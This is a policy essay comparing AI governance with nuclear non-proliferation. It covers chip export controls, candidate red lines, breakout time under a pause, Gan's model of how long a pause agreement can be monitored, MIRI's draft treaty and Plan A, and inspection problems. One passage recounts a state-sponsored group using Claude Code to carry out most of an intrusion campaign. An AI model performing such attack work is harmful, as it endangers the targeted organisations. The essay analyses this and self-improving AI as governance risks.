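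The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A source said this was partly because American companies are getting better at preventing distillation, and that the new rule could delay the model until 2027.

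Longer gaps between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a Chinese company is two months behind the frontier whenever it releases a model, and falls another month behind each month until its next release. With six months between releases, its lag runs from two months to eight and averages five. With twelve months between them, it runs from two to fourteen and averages eight. China's overall lag would grow less than this because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

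This evidence is still thin, because it comes from unnamed people and concerns what a company expects. Moonshot also still has some overseas access. The companies are adapting too. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models three or four times its size. The rule did not cause all the trouble, since the distillation safeguards were already slowing Z.ai down.

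A country close to the frontier may not stay there. Moonshot, which publishes the world's best open-weight model, apparently believes that one foreign regulation could double the time it needs for its next major release. Most countries have no company as capable as Moonshot. South Korea has long faced a similar limit on its nuclear programme, because it needs American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel.

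### Chips that are already installed

One reply is that a supplier can refuse to sell more chips but cannot easily take back those it has sold. A chip in a foreign data centre keeps working when relations turn bad. The American government has partly accepted this. BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May that did not require genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to stop using or servicing the chips they had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance does not define a genuine operator, and the permission lasts only "until further notice".

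The November rule puts more pressure on existing sites. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that was already providing significant compute to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence or may "face future export restrictions". The threat depends on the operator wanting more chips later, so an operator that already has all it needs has less reason to comply.

Smuggled chips are even harder to recover. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. American officials are interested in technology that would verify a chip's location, which could help them catch smugglers but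 would not stop the chip from working.

Installed chips lose much of their relative value because the leaders keep adding more. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year. If a country with 2 per cent of the world's compute could buy no more for two years, its share would fall to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent at those rates.

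A cut-off would therefore be very damaging to a country trying to reach a moving threshold. It would do much less to keep a country from a fixed threshold, because better algorithms would make its existing chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, the same chips could do nine times as much effective training after two years. The country would be much further behind the leaders, but it could train a better model than it could when supplies stopped.

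## What would count as crossing the line with AI, and whether states would hold back

A country that can enrich uranium but has no bomb is refraining from building one, and nearly everyone would agree that it had crossed a line if it did. It is harder to say what a country with advanced AI would be refraining from, because its companies already train powerful models and people use them every day. Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that AI has no equivalent of the unbuilt bomb, and that the history of nuclear restraint is therefore a poor guide to how countries will behave.

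### Why critics think the comparison misleads

Comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project is popular in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that a president who orders a nuclear launch kills people directly, while the head of an AI company who releases a model may put millions at risk of harm that comes later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power, because in both cases one person can make an enormous decision alone.

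Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for AI Frontiers, list three differences:

- AI is far more general. Nuclear power provides less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is a weapon. AI has uses in almost every industry.
- AI has no ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.
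- A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one transforms its position. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

The point about ingredients is stronger if the threshold is fixed, because a country might reach it with a published model. It is weaker if the threshold keeps moving, because reaching it then takes chips that suppliers can still withhold. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that their third difference might disappear if someone built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and gained a lasting advantage from being first.

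Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, reject the comparison more completely. Many arms-control treaties limit the number of weapons each side may have, and inspectors count them. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI this way. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein in the evening, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument, as they disclose.)

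Dodge and Hochberg's example is a strong argument against a treaty that tries to regulate what people do with a model, but a weaker one against limits on chips, which inspectors could count. They claim that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power either, yet they want the United States to keep chips, chipmaking tools and cloud services from China, including chips already in use abroad. That policy also requires someone to know where the chips are. They could reply that inspections need China's cooperation and refusing to sell does not. They also expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, but that is an objection to trusting China, and it would apply to many kinds of treaty.

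### Where AI has no counterpart

The table compares the main parts of a nuclear weapons programme with their nearest equivalents in AI.

| Part of the programme | Nuclear weapons | Nearest equivalent in AI | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Compute, or the weights of a published model | Partial |
| Plant | Enrichment or reprocessing plant | Data centre | Partial |
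| Weaponisation | Turning the material into an explosive device | Adapting a model for attack | Weak, because an ordinary model may be enough |
| Test | A nuclear explosion | None | No equivalent that outsiders could detect |
| Delivery | Missile or aircraft | None | An internet connection is often enough |
| Inspection | The IAEA accounts for nuclear material | None | No international body inspects data centres |

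Compute is the usual stand-in for fissile material, but nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda explains why in a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only a couple of isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and physics largely determines how much of them a bomb needs, so the IAEA can use fixed figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The danger of an AI model depends on its data, design and training as well as on compute, so two developers with the same number of chips may produce very different models.

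To make material for a bomb, the operators of an enrichment plant have to raise the share of U-235 well above what most power stations use, and inspectors can measure that share. But a data centre uses the same chips and electricity to train a dangerous model as a harmless one.

AI's lack of an equivalent to a nuclear test may matter most politically. In 1945 the destruction of Hiroshima showed everyone that nuclear weapons existed and worked. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", because models improve step by step while companies and armed forces gradually adopt them. Governments might then disagree for years about whether anyone had crossed a line, even if they had agreed beforehand where it was.

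### Four places to draw a line

Even without an exact equivalent of the bomb, governments could choose an act and agree not to do it. The table compares four candidates.

| Possible line | Who decides | Is it a distinct act? | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier training run | Mainly company executives | Yes, but the limit is somewhat arbitrary | High |
| Running models at very large scale | Data-centre operators and their customers | No | High |
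| Adapting a model for weapons or attack | Armed forces, spies, criminals or anyone with a copy | Sometimes | Low for most people, higher for armed forces |
| Automating AI research | Executives and researchers at a few companies | No | Very high for a company that could lead |

**A frontier training run** is the easiest of these to define because it has a clear beginning and end. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare and monitor any run above a set amount of computation. National laws would bind the AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters, because they, not the governments, would usually do the training.

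A fixed limit on compute becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because the compute needed to train a given model falls. The amount of plutonium in a significant quantity does not shrink in this way. Suppose a treaty set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth as much, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than Britain's Isambard-AI could supply in 90 days. Governments could lower the limit every year, but it would then cover more and more ordinary projects.

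A country that stopped training frontier models would lose business as well as military potential, because companies sell those models. It would lose less under an agreement like the one Daley examines, which would let both sides keep training as long as they declared their runs.

**Running models at very large scale** could be as dangerous as training them. A hundred thousand copies of a capable hacking model could attack far more targets than one copy. But companies already run many copies for customers and add more as demand grows, so no particular number of copies marks the point where a business becomes a threat. The closest thing to a distinct act of crossing the line would be a company moving a large share of its chips from customers to a single secret project. It could do that without buying any equipment, and a government that rented the capacity might not have to tell the company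 what the project was for.

**Adapting a model for weapons or attack** looks most like building a bomb. An agreement could forbid a military laboratory, for example, from training a model on secret data about explosives. But hackers often don't need to adapt a model. Dodge and Hochberg recount how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, against about thirty targets without having to train a special model. The tool carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself, and about four of the intrusions succeeded.

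Governments might lose a good deal by giving up AI attacks, even though most people would lose nothing. Armed forces want the capability, and defenders need a very similar one. A model that searches a hospital's software for flaws does much the same work whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Casting plutonium metal, by contrast, has hardly any civilian use.

**Automating AI research** is the line with the most at stake. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they might develop better systems, which could then do the research even faster. A country that got there first might gain a lead that nobody could close. Horowitz and Kahn allow that in this situation, whether a country has AI could matter as much as whether it has nuclear weapons.

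Yet a company might not decide to cross this line on any particular day. Its researchers hand tasks over to AI one at a time, beginning with writing code. If AI did half of the research work almost instantly, and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments also take time and compute. Still, most of the acceleration would come from the last few tasks, and handing over each of them would look like an ordinary improvement in productivity.

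Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, similarly concludes that rival governments are unlikely to know exactly when a cycle of self-improvement has properly begun in another country. The company developing the AI may not be sure either.

A leader also has the least reason to abstain here. As Daley notes, monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none, and a leader that expected a lasting monopoly would lose by giving its rivals warning. The four lines therefore raise a problem that is mostly absent with nuclear weapons. A frontier training run is fairly easy to define but is an imperfect measure of danger, while automated research may be much more dangerous and is hard to define.

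### What the nuclear record shows

An optimist could point out that only ten of the 33 countries that have had enrichment or reprocessing technology built nuclear weapons. If countries treated AI the same way, most of those capable of crossing a dangerous line would choose not to.

That percentage depends heavily on which countries count as capable. By Lodgaard's figures, thirteen countries never got beyond laboratory quantities. Excluding those, half of the other twenty built weapons.

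The opposite mistake is to count nearly every industrial country as capable. Sagan (2010) criticises a 2005 Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. Such a long list makes restraint look more common than it was, because it includes countries that could not have built a weapon quickly even if they had tried. People who describe every advanced economy as close to an AI threshold risk the same error if they then treat each country that stays below it as an example of restraint.

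Many of the governments that stopped short of a nuclear weapon had started work on one. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 latent countries, of which 27 had a weapons programme at some point and only ten finished a weapon. It is encouraging that a government can start a programme and stop. But some stopped because of bombing, sanctions or technical failure, so their cases don't show that they would have held back if left alone.

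Forecasts from the 1960s are better evidence for optimism. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He also thought that the cost of a weapon might fall by a factor of two to five, after which many more countries could follow. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built one. McNamara was well informed and still overestimated how far the bomb would spread, and people who now expect dangerous AI to spread everywhere could be making the same mistake. But he was wrong partly because governments worked hard to prevent what he predicted, so the reasons for restraint matter more than the percentage.

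### What held states back, and whether it applies to AI

*Toward a More Proliferated World* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) credits three main barriers with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons: American promises to defend allies, treaties, and tough penalties for countries caught trying to build a bomb. Most countries also gave up little of civilian value by not building one.

Alliances reduce a country's need for its own bomb, as they have for Japan. The United States has also threatened to withdraw protection from allies that seemed tempted to build one. It could likewise defend allies against AI attacks and give them access to its best models, and threaten to withdraw both. It might have more leverage than it had over nuclear weapons, because its allies depend on American chips.

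But alliances mainly restrained countries that were behind, and did not stop the United States or the Soviet Union from building thousands of weapons. The countries closest to most of the proposed AI lines are the United States and China, and neither has a protector that could persuade it to stop. Allies also want AI for their economies, and a military guarantee doesn't meet that need.

Treaties worked partly because the two strongest rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. They formed what Asterisk calls a tacit partnership, and serious negotiations in Geneva from 1965 led to the NPT in 1968. In return for renouncing the bomb, states get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

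Panda calls finding a similar bargain for AI a "tall task". A country can receive a reactor and its fuel without the means to make a bomb, but a country that received the strongest AI models for peaceful use would already have much of what it needed for harmful use. Providing access through the supplier's servers would reduce that risk but create the dependence that sovereign AI programmes are meant to avoid.

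American restrictions on chips already serve as penalties in AI, but they do not yet reward restraint. The rule of November 2026 applies to companies with headquarters in China, whatever kind of model they train. It may slow those companies down, but they cannot escape it by avoiding dangerous research, so it gives them no reason to stop at any particular line. The sanctions on Iran, by comparison, came with an offer of relief if it accepted limits.

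Countries can forgo the technology for making nuclear weapons with little loss to civilian nuclear power, and this condition is the hardest to reproduce with AI. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that countries can run reactors safely without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The United States has nonproliferation arrangements with nearly fifty countries, under which its partners receive reactor fuel. The article goes too far in saying that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since Japan plans to burn the recovered plutonium in power stations. But its main point holds, since South Korea and Finland both generate nuclear electricity without an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

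Giving up AI development would be far more expensive than giving up nuclear weapons development. The historian Adam Tooze relays a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock-market crash (Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*). Stopping the AI boom might well cause one. Participants in a February 2026 meeting run by the Federation of American Scientists put the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. Private investors are paying for much of that and expect a return.

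Tooze's comparison is with a halt to all AI, and a narrower promise would cost much less. Agreeing not to use AI to design pathogens would hardly affect a country's banks, shops or software companies. The economic objection is therefore a serious problem for limits on frontier training and automated research, but a small one for a ban on particular weapons.

None of these barriers is permanent, even for nuclear weapons. Brewer and colleagues warned in 2020 that American allies were losing confidence in American protection, that countries were finding ways around sanctions, and that great-power rivalry was making cooperation harder. Debates since then in Japan and South Korea suggest they were right to worry about the allies.

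### When companies and individuals hold the capability

The figure of ten out of 33 refers to governments, which have always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes. Private companies, however, design, own and sell the most capable AI systems. Participants in the February meeting stressed that the American government is not the main builder of AI, so it cannot control the technology through secrecy and direct orders as it controlled the early atomic programme.

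One company can already have abilities that used to belong mainly to intelligence agencies. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest was 27 years old. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access. No government had to approve the research that produced the model. Dodge and Hochberg describe the capability as beyond anything a state can achieve, but that is hard to check because intelligence agencies do not publish the flaws they find.

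Companies may be easier to restrain than states in some ways. They have to obey the law, and they can lose customers, staff and investors. But the head of an AI company may need far fewer people to agree before releasing a model than a Japanese prime minister would before building a bomb.

Individuals with open-weight models are a different problem because there can be so many of them. Suppose every capable actor has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back in a given year, and each decides independently. The table shows the result for different numbers of actors.

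| Number of capable actors | Expected number that cross the line in a year | Chance that all of them hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.009 | 99.1% |
| 33 | 0.033 | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

With ten thousand capable actors, restraint would therefore be nearly useless even if a far larger share of them held back than in the nuclear case. The methods used to persuade states not to build nuclear weapons would not help much either. No one can offer a security guarantee to thousands of unknown people, and sanctions only work on people whom the police or a foreign government can identify.

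The calculation wrongly treats every actor as equally dangerous. A person with one server cannot train a frontier model or run a hundred thousand copies of one. Individuals matter most where a single copy of a model is enough to do great damage. Expert help with a biological weapon might be an example, though Horowitz and Kahn thought in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether AI gave unskilled people the ability to make one. For dangers that require large data centres, the relevant actors are still a fairly small number of companies and governments.

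### The case for a narrow line

Supporters of the nuclear comparison can give up the broad lines and defend a much narrower one, such as a ban on using AI to kill large numbers of people. It would be easy to understand, and nearly every business could obey it at no cost. It would also have a better nuclear precedent than the 33 countries, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. On this view, the record of not using the bomb is more relevant to AI than the record of not building it, since many actors already have powerful models.

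The United States and China could give AI more control over launching their nuclear weapons, but both have repeatedly promised to leave that decision to humans, the Modern War Institute article reports. They give up little by holding back, because neither wants a malfunction to start a nuclear war. Russia, however, reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system meant to allow retaliation if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The American and Chinese promises are also hard to verify, and governments have not defined exactly what human control means.

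Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting doubted that a full equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system was possible for AI, though some thought small agreements were. The federation suggests that governments, laboratories and companies begin by setting red lines around especially dangerous uses. It recommends that they specify which system and use they mean, because debates about "AI" as a single thing make no progress.

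This is the best defence of the comparison, and it works for states. Most governments have strong reasons not to cause mass casualties, and would still have them if AI made it easier. But fear of retaliation has probably helped prevent nuclear war, and an AI attack may be harder to trace than a missile. A small group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not fear retaliation at all.

A ban on mass-casualty use also takes effect very late, because a country would break it only once it had used AI to kill many people. The NPT, by contrast, forbids most states to build a bomb, which is several steps before anyone could use it, so other countries may have time to respond. Governments could move the line for AI a little earlier by forbidding developers to train models specifically to design biological weapons. That would be a more distinct act, somewhat like casting plutonium metal,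 though vaccine developers might need some of the same knowledge.

Companies would have to carry out such a rule, so much of the work would fall to national governments. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. The United States could forbid its companies to train models for biological weapons without waiting for China, and they would lose almost no business. A ban on automated AI research would be harder to adopt alone, because each government would worry that its rival was continuing the research in secret.

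## Whether a dash for advanced AI could be seen and answered in time

A government might accept a limit on automated AI research if it expected to notice a rival breaking the limit in time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal rested on similar reasoning, since it aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having the material for a bomb. In AI, breakout time is the time needed to go from a permitted level of capability to a prohibited one. It is harder to estimate than nuclear breakout time, and it can shrink even while everyone keeps the agreement.

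### Setting a limit by time to danger

Most proposals for pausing AI development would stop companies at a fixed level, such as today's frontier or a maximum amount of training compute. In September 2026, ahead of an expected summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, one supporter of a pause suggested starting from breakout time instead, as the Iran deal did. Negotiators would first decide what counts as gravely dangerous, such as AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. They would then set the permitted level low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach the dangerous level.

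Much of that period is a safety margin. Governments are slow to react, so the aim is at least one year of real warning. An estimate of three years could be three times too long and still leave them enough time, but the same error in a one-year estimate would leave four months, which may not be enough.

AI needs a wide margin because each advance can speed up the next, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability may take less time than the fifth before it. The last stretch of uranium enrichment is also short, but engineers can calculate in advance how long it will take, and uranium enriched to 60 per cent does not make the centrifuges run faster. Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI system that helps build its successor.

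Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by limiting how many chips anyone can hold. The September proposal also considers destroying some of the strongest existing models, because its author thought self-improving AI might be only one or two years away. Their destruction would be very hard to verify, and everyone would still have the open-weight models. If the danger is one to two years ahead of the frontier and open-weight models are half a year behind it, deleting every closed model would leave a breakout time of one and a half to two and a half years, and any additional time would have to come from limits on chips.

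### How quickly a follower could catch a leader that has stopped

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models how much warning a pause would give. The model covers a leader and a follower six months behind. It begins when the leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader would take 18 months, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the progress and only 3 on the second. If a pause began at the halfway point and someone broke it, there would therefore be very little time before AI surpassed human scientists.

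The follower advances in two ways:

Follower's progress in a month = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second term is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader's work. It shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower gains 2.5 points from its own research and a tenth of the remaining gap from diffusion. At first it gains 12.5 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in eight months. By the time the gap is 20 points, it gains only 4.5 points a month, so catching up takes roughly twice as long as it would at the initial rate.

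In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but has a catch-up time of 12 months. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development. They imply that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, though nobody has measured that share.

A leader that pauses alone can therefore do so for about a year before the follower overtakes it. If both pause, the gap stays the same, but the follower's catch-up time still falls because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause can use far more chips than one that cheats on the first day.

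| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Detections per month needed to deter cheating | Worth the cost of monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time at zero in the main example, so the window equals the catch-up time.

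### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

To find out how long an agreement could last, Gan gives each country a score for each outcome:

| Outcome for one country | Score |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

If the other country catches a cheat in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Let p be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating does not pay as long as:

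1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This is true when p is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. Inspectors have to reach that figure before the response window closes, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing rather than racing and will not spend more than that on checking the other. With the costs Gan assumes, spending 1.5 achieves a detection rate of 0.056 a month. At that rate, it takes 6.89 months to have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat. The follower's catch-up time falls below this critical window of 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, adequate monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

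The date changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | Month 25.5 |
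| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Month 31.8 is close to the end of the example's three-year pause. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, which is shorter than the critical window.

Gan presents the calibration as an illustration, and no evidence supports the values it assumes the two countries place on survival and control. It also sets a low standard for deterrence. Even if a 32 per cent chance of detection deters a calculating government, a less cautious one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To catch 90 per cent of attempts within 12 months, inspectors would need about 0.19 detections a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

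A follower that overtakes the leader during the pause can still lose. In Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full three years, the leader still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example by allowing a decisive cyberattack.

The threat to restart may not be believable either, a problem that also affects threats to build a nuclear bomb. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A leader that believed this figure would rather keep waiting than join the race, and its rival would know that. Racing would be safe enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of joint safety research, and the agreement would then last only until month 10.4.

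The exact dates therefore deserve little weight. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from the growth of compute during the pause. An agreement that stopped the stock of chips from growing would remove most of the problem.

### What many latent powers would change

Gan's model has two countries. If every advanced economy is close to a dangerous level of AI, an agreement has to work even against the one that could catch up fastest.

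One of Gan's formulas gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of chips would slow a smaller country. It covers a follower that learns nothing more from the leader once the pause begins. For a country six months behind, the catch-up time in months is:

17.3 × ln(1 + 0.293 ÷ √c)

ln is the natural logarithm and c is the country's research compute as a share of the leader's. The 0.293 halves with each year of the pause. A lag of six months is plausible even for a country with no AI company of its own, because the country could start from an open-weight model.

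| Follower's compute | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| A quarter | 8.0 months | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |
| A tenth | 11.3 months | 6.6 months | 3.6 months |
| A hundredth | 23.7 months | 15.6 months | 9.5 months |

A country with a hundredth of the leader's compute would at first give nearly two years' warning. The later columns assume that the country's stock of chips grows as fast as the leader's and that it has an experienced team, so they probably exaggerate the danger from most countries. They also show why control of the chip supply matters so much, since a small country that could not buy more chips would stay near the first column.

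Extra countries would still make an agreement harder to keep, because inspectors would have more places to watch. A leader that caught a third country cheating might also restart its own programme, so one cheat could end the pause for everyone. Unequal prospects would make an agreement less durable too. Gan's main example assumes that each side would win half the control in an open race. If the follower expected 40 per cent, the agreement would last less than three months, because the follower would gain less from keeping it and be more tempted to cheat. Most latent powers would expect far less than 40 per cent. But they depend on American chips and often on American protection, and the model leaves out both.

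A country might also leave an AI agreement openly. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, slightly longer than the ninety days in the NPT. He bases the figure on the fastest construction so far of a frontier data centre, and on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members. Four months would give the other members time to prepare to resume their own work, but very little time for diplomacy.

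### A treaty draft and Plan A

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence because its researchers expect it to kill everyone. Its report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training but keep today's useful AI applications available. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns this approach into legal articles, with numbers it describes as best guesses.

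Under the draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is a quarter of the estimate for DeepSeek's R1 and a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ operations, so a company could not get round the cap by building on an old model. Developers would need approval for runs above 10²² operations, and smaller runs would have no oversight.

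The draft also requires owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at a realistic speed, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Someone who secretly linked a hundred such groups could break the cap in 18 days, but would need about 25 years to match the training of Grok 4 using the same training methods. The limits therefore leave a wide margin as long as training methods do not improve much, so the draft also restricts research on better algorithms and chips, although such research is much harder to police than hardware.

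The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let development go much further before pausing it. In Gan's outline, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5 per cent of chips through audited sites and would need one to two years to develop the verification technology.

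| | Treaty draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When development stops | As soon as the treaty takes effect | 2035 |
| Permitted level | Far below today's largest training runs | Top human experts |
| Main check | Monitoring of every group of chips above 16 H100s | Tracking of 98.5% of chips, with training only at audited sites |
| Planned end | None fixed | Restart in 2040 |

Plan A would give up fewer of AI's benefits, but it would leave a much smaller gap between the permitted level and a dangerous one. The untracked 1.5 per cent of chips is also a lot, about 660,000 of the roughly 44 million H100-equivalents in the world in mid-2026. One group with all of them could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about three weeks. It would still have far less compute than the official projects, so Plan A's safety depends on whether a secret project has to beat them or only has to reach some fixed dangerous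 level.

The five-year pause is also much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* uses the term "dry tinder" for the same danger, in which compute piles up during a badly designed pause and makes later progress faster and more dangerous. The treaty draft shares this weakness because it would let chip factories keep producing as long as inspectors tracked the output. Plan A also assumes that governments have about ten years before someone can assemble compute that nobody can track.

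Both designs start with the United States and China, so both need a way to deal with everyone else. MIRI argues that a coalition of these two countries and their allies could deny outsiders the hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies dominate the supply of fast memory those chips need. Members would offer supervised compute to countries that joined and use sanctions, and ultimately sabotage, against those that raced. MIRI concedes that researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and that better algorithms there could slowly erode the coalition's advantage. Its argument is convincing for projects that need huge clusters, but denying hardware would not help with capabilities that published models already have.

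Neither design is close to adoption. Before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a US policy institute, warned that key groups might not take up the idea of slowing frontier development until one of the two governments treated it as at least possible.

### What inspectors could see

In 1949 American and British aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviet Union had the bomb. A breakthrough in AI would leave no such airborne trace, so inspectors would have to look for preparations for it.

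| What they would check | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Counting them, installing cameras, or adding location checks to the chips | Smuggled or hidden chips |
| Whether a site is training a model | Measuring power, heat and network traffic | Permitted work uses the same chips |
| What the site trained | Having operators declare their work and rerunning some of it | It can expose a company's methods |
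| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews and resident auditors | Ideas need no large building |

Counting chips is the easiest of these checks to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could begin at once if governments let them into the data centres, whereas location checks need special technology on the chips. The treaty draft would add surprise inspections, requiring a country to admit inspectors to a suspect site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

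Governments may refuse this access even if they intend to comply, because an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is following the rules can often learn other things there. Daley compares missile silos with the fermenters used in biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and has only one use, but a fermenter may be used to make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. A large data centre is as easy to find as a silo but has mixed uses, like a fermenter. Records of its activity could show how often a company runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

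Daley describes how this could undermine an agreement. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other side then has more doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement on that side use those doubts to demand more access. Those demands make the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI tools may speed up the cycle because they can extract more secrets from the same records.

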